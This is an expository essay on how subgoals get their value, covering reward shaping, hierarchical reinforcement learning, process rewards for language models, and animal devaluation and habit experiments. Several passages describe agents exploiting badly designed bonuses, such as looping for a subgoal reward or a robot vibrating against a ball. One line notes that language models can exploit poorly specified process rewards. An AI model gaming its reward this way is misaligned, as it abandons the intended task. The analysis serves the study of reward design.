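V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is an action, s′ is a possible next state, and R is the reward for the step. For each action, the agent adds the step's reward to the discounted value of the next state and averages the sum over the possible next states. The value of s is the highest of these averages. At B, stepping left gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 and stepping right gives 0.9, so B is worth 0.9. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) reports that Bellman proved only one set of optimal values satisfies the equation.

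Yudkowsky's shortcut of looking one step ahead works only if nothing before the end has a value of its own. Bellman's equation doesn't need that condition, because it adds the reward of each step. If a puddle at B made the reward for stepping there −0.2, A would be worth −0.2 + 0.81 = 0.61, and B would still be worth 0.9.

The shortcut still requires its other condition, that what follows from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. For the driver with the steam shovel, "in the car" is therefore not detailed enough to describe a state. "In a car with a door" and "in a car without a door" must be separate states with separate values.

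An agent that has stored these values can choose well by looking one step ahead, which is the saving Yudkowsky saw in subgoals. But it has to learn them first, and *Q-learning* is a standard method for this. The agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

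Suppose all the estimates in the corridor start at 0. The agent must first find G by chance, and when it does, it learns only that stepping right from C is worth 1. If it then walks straight down the corridor each time, it learns on the second trip that stepping right from B is worth 0.9, and on the third that stepping right from A is worth 0.81. In a corridor of a hundred squares, the value would take about a hundred such trips to reach the far end.

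### Paying for a subgoal

Rewarding the agent for reaching a subgoal is an obvious way to speed this up, but it can make the best policy one that never reaches the goal. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.5 each time the agent enters C. An agent at B that steps into C and goes on to G gets 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. If it instead keeps stepping into C and back to B, it gets 0.5 every two steps. Each reward counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 as much as the one before, so the total is 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63, which is more than the 1.4 it gets by going to G.

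A bonus below about 0.21 would have been safe here, because the loop would then be worth no more than the goal. But to find that limit, a designer would need to know the length of the loop, the discount and the value of the goal, and a designer who knew all of that would hardly need the bonus.

Klassen's lecture slides on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example without discounting. A bicycle loses 1 with each move, gets a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, and gets 100 at the goal. A move forward and a move back add up to a gain of 1, so a bicycle that repeats them for long enough can collect more than 100. Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving toward a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Slides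 from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that gets a bonus for getting the ball. It "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

In each case the designer wanted something as a means but rewarded it as if it were an end, which is the mistake Yudkowsky had warned programmers against.

### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays the agent

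F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential, and it pays the gain back if it leaves.

Suppose C has a potential of 0.5 and the other squares have 0. Stepping from B to C then earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Stepping back to B loses 0.5, which is discounted to 0.45 because it comes one step later, so the round trip gains nothing. If the agent instead goes on from C to G, it gets the goal's 1 and loses 0.5, so the whole trip from B is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, the same as with no bonus.

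On a longer path, the potential of each state the agent passes through appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything in the middle cancels:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks toward 0, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it started, so the bonuses add the same amount to every policy's return.

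Klassen sets out the general proof using Bellman's equation. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average, which E denotes:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is Bellman's equation for the problem with the bonus included, and Q − Φ solves it. The new value of every action is therefore its old value minus Φ(s). This amount is the same for all actions in a state, so the best action stays the best. The values under any fixed policy change by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

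If a run ends after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't vanish, so the designer should give every ending state a potential of 0. If the goal G had a potential of −2, entering it would bring a penalty of 1.8 and a reward of only 1, so the agent would stay away. Without discounting, Klassen's version of the theorem requires a final state that the agent can't leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy must be certain to reach it eventually.

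Ng and his co-authors also proved a partial converse. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), this was the only kind of added bonus that preserved the best policies, given certain assumptions about how states can follow one another. Other kinds of bonus can also be harmless in a particular environment. With a bonus of 0.1 for entering C, for example, the agent in the corridor would still head for G. But a designer who uses another kind without knowing the environment has no guarantee that it will preserve the best policies. The notes add that Evan Porteus had established a similar result in 1975, and they trace shaping to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 trained animals in complex behaviour through simple steps.

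### What potential to choose

The natural choice for the potential is the value function. In the corridor, this gives A a potential of 0.81, B 0.9, C 1 and G 0. Each step to the right then gives a total reward of 0, including the last one, where the agent gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses the potential of C. Stepping back from B to A gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and stepping back from C to B gives −0.19. The agent can now recognize a mistake from the next reward, without waiting for the final outcome.

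A designer who knew the value function would have already solved the problem, so the potential has to be an estimate. Klassen describes how Ng and his co-authors estimated it for a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

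In another version, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If the whole journey takes about t steps and the agent has collected n flags, the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. With t = 40, this is −36 at the start, −28 after the first flag and −4 after the last. Each flag is a subgoal, and reaching it raises the potential by 8 because the agent has about eight fewer steps to go.

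A poor estimate can slow learning. According to the Brown University slides, it can make the agent waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the best policy doesn't change. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) attribute the gain from good shaping to a "reward horizon" that concentrates exploration on a critical part of the problem.

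According to *Reward Shaping*, Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a designer can get the same benefits by leaving the reward alone and adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates. This fits Yudkowsky's design, in which programmers give an AI a subgoal by telling it a fact. The potential works like an initial guess about what leads where, which experience can correct. The bonus of 0.5 for entering C is part of the reward itself, so no experience would lead the agent to discount it.

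### Subtasks and what lies outside them

A designer often knows how a task divides into parts as well as which states are promising. In *MAXQ*, a method that Dietterich first published in the 1990s, the programmer defines a hierarchy of subtasks and the agent learns how to carry out each one. In his example, a taxi on a grid of 25 squares must fetch a passenger from one of four places and deliver him to another. Each action gives a reward of −1 and a delivery gives 20. The whole task consists of "get" and "put", and both use "navigate", which uses single moves.

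Dietterich splits the value of starting a subtask a, while carrying out a parent task i, into two parts:

Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)

V is the reward the agent expects during the subtask, and C is the reward it expects afterwards, while completing the parent task. Suppose the passenger is one move away and his destination is seven moves from there. The move earns −1 and completes "navigate", so C for "navigate" is 0. Picking him up earns another −1 and completes "get". Completing the whole task then takes seven moves and one action to put him down, which earns 20 − 8 = 12. The total is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

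This separation lets the agent learn once how to reach a place and use that knowledge both to fetch the passenger and to deliver him. While fetching him, it can ignore where he wants to go. But a subtask that ignores the larger task may finish in the wrong place.

Dietterich shows this with a robot that starts in a room with two doors and has to reach a goal in the next room. Each move earns a reward of −1. The first subtask is to leave the room, and the programmer treats both doors as equally good. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. If the robot starts four moves from the upper door and two from the lower one, it takes the lower door because that is the quickest way out. It then reaches the goal in eight moves, although going through the upper door would have taken only six.

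The robot's policy is *recursively optimal*, which means that each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it. It isn't *hierarchically optimal*, which would mean it was the best overall of the policies that respect the hierarchy. Dietterich proves that his learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy. He accepts this weaker standard because it lets the agent solve each subtask without considering the larger task it serves, and so reuse the solution in other tasks.

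The programmer can repair the example by giving the upper door a value of −2 and the lower door −6. But Dietterich concedes that the programmer has to guess such values. Dean and Lin had shown how to start with guesses and revise them until the policy is hierarchically optimal, but their method requires solving the problem repeatedly and may save no time. In his own experiments, Dietterich usually gave 0 to every acceptable ending and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to all the others.

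Even this can go wrong. Suppose the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal *or* leaves the room, and the robot can move back through the doors. It may then leave the second room by the nearest door, return to the first room, leave that room again, and repeat this forever.

Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep hierarchical optimality while still letting subtasks ignore irrelevant details. Their approach adds a third term to Dietterich's two, for the reward that comes after the parent task has ended:

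Q = (reward during the action) + (reward while completing the subtask) + (reward after leaving the subtask)

| Door | First move | Rest of the way out | After the door | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | −1 | −1 | −6 | −8 |
| Upper | −1 | −3 | −2 | −6 |

Without the third term, the lower door looks better, at −2 against −4. With it, the upper door is better. The third term is what a subgoal has to inherit from its context. It serves the same purpose as Yudkowsky's requirement that the driver get into the car *and leave it in working order*, except that it can also grade the acceptable ways of finishing. But the same subtask may need a different third term in each place where the agent uses it. In the two-door room, this takes only two numbers, one for each door. Andre and Russell tested their method on two variants of the taxi problem and report faster learning, better policies,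 and skills that transferred from one problem to another.

### Todorov's desirability function

Bellman's equation is hard to solve because the values and the best actions depend on each other. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, removes this difficulty for one class of problems by using a quantity he calls the "desirability function".

In these problems, the agent would drift from state x to each next state x′ with probability p(x′|x) if it did nothing. It doesn't pick an action from a list. It chooses its own probabilities, u(x′|x), and pays more the further they are from the passive ones. The price is the average of log(u/p), weighted by u. Each state also has a cost q(x). Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from x to the end. Todorov defines the desirability of x as

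z(x) = exp(−v(x))

so a state is more desirable if less cost lies ahead.

When the agent chooses u, it wants to keep down the price of steering plus the expected cost from the next state, which together come to Σ u log(u/(pz)). This is lowest when u is proportional to p × z. The agent simply takes the probabilities of drifting and tilts them toward desirable states. The lowest possible sum is then −log Σ p(x′|x) z(x′). Adding q(x) gives v(x), and turning v into z gives

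z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

This equation no longer contains a "max". A state's desirability is the average desirability of the states it would drift into, reduced according to its own cost. Solving ordinary simultaneous equations gives all the desirabilities at once.

For example, suppose a robot is in a hall between a kitchen and a cellar, and would drift into each with probability 1/2 if it didn't steer. The hall costs 1. The task ends in either room, at a cost of 0 in the kitchen and 2 in the cellar. The kitchen's desirability is exp(0) = 1 and the cellar's is exp(−2) = 0.135. The hall's is exp(−1) × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.135) = 0.209, which corresponds to an expected cost of 1.57. To achieve this, the robot should head for the kitchen with probability 0.5/0.568 = 0.88. Drifting would cost more, 2 on average, and so would steering so as to always reach the kitchen, at 1.69.

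Because the equation is linear, solutions for different goals can be added. Suppose the robot has solved two problems, one in which only the kitchen is acceptable and one in which only the cellar is, both at no final cost. In each, the hall has a desirability of exp(−1) × 0.5 = 0.184. The solution to the original problem is the kitchen solution plus 0.135 times the cellar solution, which gives the hall 0.184 + 0.135 × 0.184 = 0.209 again. If the cellar's cost later falls to 0.5, its weight becomes exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and the hall's desirability becomes 0.296, without the robot having to solve anything again. This works for goals that differ only in their final costs, with the same drift and the same costs along the way.

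Adding goals like this also makes a state with several good outcomes better than a state with one. Todorov describes this as a preference for tolerating error. If both rooms cost 0, the hall has an expected cost of 1, because the robot doesn't need to steer. If only the kitchen is acceptable, the expected cost is 1.69. In an ordinary shortest-path problem, a second route of the same length would not lower the cost.

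On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's algorithm found shortest paths about five times faster than a standard method. But its assumptions exclude many problems. They require a penalty for control of this particular form, and they only let the agent make transitions that could also happen by drifting. The equation is also no longer linear if the agent discounts the future.

### Crediting steps of reasoning

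A language model that writes out a long solution to a maths problem is in much the same position as the agent in the corridor. With an *outcome reward*, it gets 1 for a correct final answer and nothing for the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but don't identify which step led to success or failure. A *process reward* scores each step, which gives more feedback, but it is harder to collect and easier for the model to exploit if the designer specifies it badly. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) connects this with the older theory, since turning an outcome reward into process rewards is a kind of reward shaping.

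One approach is to have people judge whether each step is correct, which is expensive. Another is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given point and count how often it gets the right answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality this way, as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the steps so far. This is the value function from the corridor example, applied to the steps of a solution.

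*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a step should get credit for how much it changes this probability. To use invented numbers, suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 60 per cent to 55, while a step in a different partial solution raises it from 25 to 45. Scoring each step by the probability after it favours the first, even though that step made success less likely. Scoring by the change gives the first step −5 points and the second +20.

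If the changes are measured using the model's own chances of success, adding them doesn't help training, because standard training with an outcome reward already credits each step this way and the update keeps the same direction. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure the changes with a different model, the "prover". They credit each step only with its own change, not with later losses, so the bonuses don't cancel as potentials do, and the choice of prover matters.

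A prover that is too strong can solve the problem from anywhere, so its chance of success hardly changes even if a step merely repeats the question. A prover that is too weak fails after any step. A suitable prover can be made by letting the original model make K attempts and keeping the best. If the model's chance of success is 10 per cent after a bad step and 30 per cent after a good one, four attempts succeed 34 and 76 per cent of the time, assuming that it can recognize a correct answer, so the gap grows from 20 points to 42. With fifty attempts, both figures are above 99 per cent and the gap almost disappears.

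The researchers tested this on maths problems with Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They sampled solutions from the prover, had it continue from various points to estimate its chances of success, and trained a verifier to predict changes in those chances. When the verifier guided a search for solutions, accuracy was more than 8 per cent higher than with a verifier that scored only finished solutions, and the search used computing 1.5 to 5 times more efficiently. In reinforcement learning, the new rewards made training five to six times more sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent. Earlier automated process rewards had gained only 1 or 2 per cent over outcome rewards.

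*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, reports trying a wide range of process rewards on three sizes of model and two datasets, and finding none that worked. The researchers divided the reasoning into steps in several ways and scored the steps using another language model's judgements, rules that checked intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. Plausible scores for linear algebra were very different from those for logical inference. Their failure shows how hard it is to judge the worth of a step by looking at the step itself. It doesn't refute Setlur and colleagues, because none of the scores they list measures how much a step changes the chance of success.

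Setlur and colleagues also argue, against the common view, that process rewards need not measure whether a step is correct, because a model may need trivial or even mistaken steps to find the answer. This is right if only the answer matters. But a student who reads the solution to learn from it also needs the steps to be correct, so for her correct reasoning is a second final goal, and the reward should include it.

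### The reward as a given

All these methods start with a reward that someone has supplied. In the corridor example, the reward for entering G is set to 1. If it were set to −1, the same equation would apply and the agent would avoid G. Todorov allows the state cost q to be any function "encoding how (un)desirable different states are", so he calculates his desirability function from desirabilities he takes as given. The maths models get their reward from a program that compares answers.

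The location of reward doesn't settle which goal is final and which things are valued only as means. When the potential of each square equals its value, entering G gives a total reward of 0, and the only nonzero rewards are penalties for going the wrong way. The agent still walks to G, but now to avoid penalties rather than to get a prize. An observer who sees only the agent's best policy can't tell these two cases apart (see "What behaviour alone can tell about a goal system"). Someone who can look inside the agent may do better, and neuroscientists have looked for signals in the brain when people reach a subgoal (see "Experiments on animals and people").

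## Experiments on animals and people

A hungry rat may press a lever for food because it expects the food and wants it, or because earlier meals strengthened a reflex to press whenever the lever is there. The rat looks the same in both cases, so psychologists tell them apart with a *devaluation test*, in which they make the food unwanted and then see whether the rat still presses.

### Spoiling the reward

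Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two types of food. The rats earned one type by pressing a lever and got the other for free. The researchers then gave some of the rats an aversion to the earned food, and gave a control group an aversion to the free food. (The usual way to create an aversion is to inject a rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, after it has eaten the food.) The rats were then allowed to press the lever again, but it no longer produced food. Those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. This happened both when the two foods had come on separate days and when they had alternated within each session.

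If the lever had still produced food, the rats could have stopped pressing because each press brought something disgusting. Without the food, they could rely only on their memory of what pressing used to bring and their new dislike of it. The control group was important because illness might make a rat wary of the whole box. The controls had also acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that it was about as strong as that of the other rats.

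A reflex theory can't explain this result. Pressing never made the rats ill, so nothing had weakened the reflex. Their pressing depended on how much they valued the food, which is the kind of evidence needed to show that a means gets its desirability from an end.

As with Rudolph and his wedding ring, the test doesn't show what kind of link connects the two. Psychologists therefore use a second test, in which they break the causal link, for example by giving the rat just as much food when it doesn't press. They call an action *goal-directed* if it responds to both changes.

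Letting an animal eat its fill of a food also devalues that food. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of Ensure, a nutritional drink. Before each test they had 45 minutes to drink either that flavour or another one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other, although they drank about the same amount of each.

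People also show the effect. *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT)* reports an experiment with 58 participants, who made an average of 354 responses for an outcome that had kept its value and 261 for one that had lost some. This difference is fairly small compared with the differences between participants (d = 0.39). But the devalued outcome's average pleasantness rating fell only from 3.5 to 2.1, so participants still had some reason to respond for it.

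### Steps that outlive their reasons

After enough practice, a rat may keep pressing a lever for food that it would refuse to eat. Psychologists call this a *habit*. Mark Bouton reviews the evidence in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021). About 360 rewarded presses can be enough to create a habit in the usual procedure, where the lever is available for half an hour or more at a time.

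There are two ways to explain a habit. On the older view, reward strengthens a bond between a situation and a response, and the rat then responds to the situation without thinking of the food. On the other view, the rat has stored a value for pressing and hasn't updated it. Suppose the agent in the corridor from the previous section has learned that stepping right from A is worth 0.81, and someone then changes the reward for entering G from 1 to −1. An agent that relies on stored values will still step right, because it has to experience the new reward before it can correct those values. An agent that plans with a map of the corridor will stop stepping right as soon as it learns that the reward at G has changed.

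*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models a rat that can either plan or act on stored values. The simulated rat gets a reward of 1 for pressing a lever and then entering the food tray, and later the food becomes worth −1. Planning gives more accurate values but takes time, so the rat plans only when the extra accuracy is worth the delay. After moderate training, it still plans and so responds to the change. After long training, it uses its stored values and keeps pressing.

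The two views differ on whether a habit involves any desirability. If the rat relies on a stored value, pressing is still desirable to it, for a reason that no longer holds. If it has only a bond between situation and response, pressing may not be desirable to it at all. The devaluation test can't distinguish the two views, because the rat would keep pressing in either case.

The amount of practice doesn't determine whether a habit forms. Bouton describes experiments in which rats could earn food by pressing a lever only while a 30-second tone was on. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. His group then compared rats that could earn food during every tone with rats that could earn it during only half of them, keeping the total number of rewarded presses the same. Only the rats that could earn food during every tone formed a habit. Bouton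 suggests that animals stop paying attention to an action once its result is predictable. But both groups formed habits when the signal was a lever sliding into the box instead of a tone, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly.

Habits can also become goal-directed again. In one experiment, Bouton's group gave rats enough training to form a habit, devalued the food, and then unexpectedly gave some of them a different food before the test. Those rats pressed less, as though they were taking the value of the food into account again. In another, rats learned to press in one box and practised until it became a habit in a second box. When the researchers tested them in the first box, their pressing was goal-directed. The rats must have kept their knowledge of what pressing was for while they weren't using it. This contradicts a recent model in which forming a habit erases that knowledge.

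Some actions are not goal-directed at first. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats whose pressing was insensitive to devaluation early in training, became sensitive with more training, and later became insensitive again. So a rat that fails the devaluation test may have forgotten the reason for an action or may never have learned it.

Researchers have struggled to produce habits in people in the laboratory. One group found that people kept responding for a devalued food after extensive training, but another group later failed to produce habits in several experiments. Bouton suggests that participants in the later experiments may have formed habits that some feature of the procedure then switched off. This is possible, since it happens in rats, but we would need separate evidence that the habits had formed, because the same explanation could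 be given for any failed attempt.

Yudkowsky expected that an individual would rarely lose track of a plan's purpose, and the habit experiments show one way it can happen. A person who drives to work on a Sunday out of habit knows that the office is closed but isn't using that knowledge.

### Chains of two actions

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, studied how value reaches an earlier step. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half learned to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half learned the opposite order. The last action brought a drink only if the rat had already performed the first. The rats practised for water, then had a single half-hour session in which they earned a sugar solution. They had learned the order, since they were most likely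 to perform the last action within two seconds of the first, but performing the last action didn't make the first more likely.

Half of the rats received an injection of lithium chloride right after the sugar session. The others received it six hours later, which was too late to give them an aversion to the sugar. The next day the rats could perform both actions but got nothing to drink. The rats with the aversion performed the last action less often than the other rats, but the first action just as often.

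In a second experiment, Balleine and colleagues gave 16 new rats the injection immediately. The next day, they removed the lever and the chain from the box and gave half of the rats the sugar solution and the other half water. When the rats could use the lever and chain again, those that had tasted the sugar performed the first action less often than those that had tasted water. Both groups performed the last action rarely, at about the same rate.

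An experiment in 1995 had produced the same pattern in rats that were full instead of ill. Filling them up on their ordinary food made them perform the last action less, but they performed the first action less only if they had also tasted the food pellets while full. Balleine and his colleagues call this *incentive learning*. The rats have to eat the food to find out what it is now worth to them. Similarly, someone who was ill after eating oysters may order them again and discover only when the plate arrives that oysters now disgust them.

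These results suggest that the first action doesn't get its value only from the last one. If it did, the rats should have performed it less when they performed the last action less. In the second experiment, they also performed the first action less even though they'd had no chance to learn anything new about the last action. The first action seems to depend on what the rat learned about the drink the last time it tasted it.

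The drop in the last action may have a different cause. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the sight of a lever so closely associated with a drink excites the rat, and that illness removes this excitement without changing the rat's estimate of the drink's value. They cite an experiment in which rats separately learned to associate a signal with food, and the signal then made them perform the last action more, but not the first. They also consider a simpler explanation with only one process. The last action may be associated with the drink's most noticeable features, which illness makes unpleasant at once, and the first action with less noticeable features, which become unpleasant only when the rat tastes the drink again.

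Instead of spoiling the food, an experimenter can *extinguish* the last action by letting the rat perform it without reward. Thrailkill and Bouton (2015), in *Extinction of chained instrumental behaviors*, trained rats to respond to one light. This response turned on a second light, and responding to the second light earned a food pellet. Some of the rats then had four sessions with only the second light, in which they could respond but got no food. Others saw the light with the lever and chain removed, and a control group stayed out of the box. In the final test, the rats that had responded without getting food performed the first action less often than the controls. Rats that had only seen the light performed it about as often as the controls overall.

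In the next experiment, 32 rats learned two separate chains that led to the same kind of pellet. Half of the rats then had the last action of one chain extinguished. These rats performed the first action of that chain less often than the first action of the other chain, and less often than the control rats did, but they performed the first action of the other chain about as often as the controls. They can't simply have lost interest in the pellet, since both chains led to it.

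Thrailkill and Bouton conclude that the rats had learned a direct association between the two actions, so that inhibiting one also weakened the other. They have also suggested that the goal of the first action may be the last action rather than the food. But Yudkowsky's rule predicts the same results. If the last action of one chain stops producing food, the first action of that chain no longer leads to food either, while the other chain still works. A rat that only sees the light doesn't find out that responding has become useless, so it has no reason to stop.

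The opposite experiment is harder for his rule to explain. In earlier work, the same researchers extinguished the *first* action and found that the rats then performed the last one less. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an end doesn't lose value because one means to it has failed. Someone who finds that a doorbell is broken will still walk in if the door is open. Thrailkill and Bouton's *Factors that influence the persistence and relapse of discriminated behavior chains* (2017) reviews the experiments and suggests that extinguishing either action weakens the other because the two have become associated.

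| What happened to the rats | First action | Last action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illness after the sugar | unchanged | less frequent |
| Illness, then another taste of the sugar | less frequent | no further change |
| The last action stopped producing food | less frequent | less frequent |
| The first action stopped working | less frequent | less frequent |

A rat's first step therefore seems to depend on both the final outcome and the next step. But the evidence for each comes from a different procedure. Thrailkill and Bouton's rats had lights to signal when to perform each action, which may have divided the chain into separate tasks, while Balleine's rats had no such lights. The groups in all these experiments were also small, often only eight rats.

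### From goals to means in people

People who like a goal may come to like the activities that serve it. In *Emotional transfer in goal systems* (2004), the psychologists Ayelet Fishbach, James Shah and Arie Kruglanski proposed that feelings pass from goals to means in proportion to how strongly people associate the two, and their results supported this. For example, if someone is proud of being fit, running may come to feel good in a similar way.

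This resembles inheritance, but the amount passed on depends on the strength of an association, not a probability. Strong associations usually go with high probabilities, because people tend to associate a goal with whatever reliably achieves it. But a vaccination may protect someone's health far better than a herbal tea, even if the tea reminds them more of being healthy. Yudkowsky's rule makes the vaccination more desirable, whereas on the association theory the tea could feel better. The association theory is about feelings, so the person may still choose the vaccination.

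Ying Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski tested another consequence of the association theory in *The dilution model* (2007). If a means serves several goals, its association with each may be weaker, so people may think it serves each one less well. Six studies supported this. In one, people who needed only to write were less likely to choose a pen that also worked as a laser pointer.

Under Yudkowsky's formula, an extra use should never make a means less desirable. Adding a laser pointer to a pen that has a 95 per cent chance of writing well leaves that chance unchanged, and the laser is at worst useless. But people may have learned that things with two functions often do neither well. Many sofa beds, for example, are uncomfortable to sit on and to sleep on. In that case, the laser is evidence that the pen writes less well, and avoiding the pen would fit the formula. Zhang and her co-authors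 attribute the effect to weaker associations. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could first let people try the pen and see that it writes well. That should change a belief about the pen's quality but might not strengthen a weak association.

Fishbach and Kruglanski worked on both papers, so tests by other laboratories would be especially useful. The studies rely mainly on what people feel, judge or choose when an experimenter draws attention to a goal or to an extra use for the means. Unlike a devaluation test, they don't show whether a person would abandon the means after losing the goal.

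### Signals of a subgoal

José Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues looked for signs of subgoals in the brain in *A neural signature of hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2011). Participants played a video game in which they drove a truck to pick up a package and then delivered it to a house. During the drive, the package sometimes jumped to a new place. For example, a package 4 km from the truck and 10 km from the house might jump to a place 10 km from the truck and 4 km from the house. The subgoal, reaching the package, is then further away, but the whole trip is still 14 km.

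If the brain tracked only progress toward the delivery, this jump should be neither good nor bad news. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, where each subtask has its own measure of success, it is bad news for the subtask of reaching the package. In three brain-imaging studies, the researchers found responses to such jumps that fitted the hierarchical account. They compared these responses with those to jumps that changed neither distance, so the responses weren't due only to seeing the package move.

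The participants didn't seem to value reaching the package for its own sake. When they could choose between packages, they chose based on the length of the whole trip, not how soon they would reach the package. So a person's brain can respond to progress toward a subgoal even if they give the subgoal no value of its own when choosing.

In a 2019 follow-up study, some of the same researchers found that the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, also responded when the subgoal came unexpectedly closer. But when the distances to the subgoal and the final goal changed together, the region's response reflected only the change in distance to the final goal. The brain may therefore track a subgoal separately only when the distance to the final goal has not also changed unexpectedly.

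Neuroscientists have also found signs of subgoals in mice. In *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, mice learned to move an object to a reward zone. Because of a bias in how the object moved, they learned to take it to a corner of the arena first. Of the neurons that responded to the object's position, 39.3 per cent responded most strongly when it was in the part of the arena with the mouse's chosen corner, compared with 28.8 per cent expected by chance. This share grew as the mice learned. The researchers interpret this as a value that the mouse assigns to the corner. It might also reflect attention, since changing direction at the corner requires more attention than moving in a straight line.

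How useful something is also changes with the goal. A compass is more useful than gold to someone who is lost, but not to someone who is shopping. In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) recorded people's brain activity while showing them the same items under different goals. Activity in the prefrontal cortex changed with how useful an item was for the current goal, while activity in sensory regions did not. They also found a pattern in the prefrontal cortex that represented value the same way regardless of the goal.

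These two findings fit the distinction between what a thing is and what it is worth as a means. A person can recognize a compass without caring about it, and sensory activity doesn't need to change when the goal does. The pattern common to all goals doesn't show that items have a fixed worth of their own, because it could represent how useful each item is for the person's current goal. Other parts of the brain could then use one signal for many tasks.

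### Where reward could come from

Reinforcement learning takes reward as given, but an animal has no programmer to supply it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward in terms of the body's needs. The body has preferred levels of temperature, water, sugar and so on, known as *set points*. An animal's *drive* is its distance from them:

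D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the present level of one bodily variable, and h*ᵢ is its set point. The numbers n and m determine how fast drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. The reward for an event is the reduction in drive that it causes:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose that only the animal's water level is wrong, and that n = 4 and m = 2, so that its drive is the square of its water shortage. If it is 10 units short, drinking 2 units reduces its drive from 100 to 64, a reward of 36. If it is 4 units short, the same drink reduces its drive from 16 to 4, a reward of 12. If it is 1 unit short, the drink leaves it with 1 unit too much, so its drive stays at 1 and it gets no reward. The formula therefore explains why the reward from the same drink depends on how short of water the animal is.

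Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this reward amounts to keeping the body stable. With a discount factor γ, the rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. The animal can't change D₀, so it collects the most reward by keeping its later drives low.

The proof needs γ to be less than 1. Suppose an animal can reduce its drive from 10 to 0 either now or one step later. If γ is 0.9, reducing it now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, so the animal should act now. Without discounting (γ = 1), both options are worth 10, and the animal has no reason to hurry.

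The reward also looks very much like a shaping bonus whose potential is minus the drive. But a shaping bonus would discount the later drive, giving D(before) − γD(after). Everything after D₀ would cancel, so the animal would get the same total whether it drank or died of thirst. Bodily reward influences behaviour because its terms don't cancel in this way.

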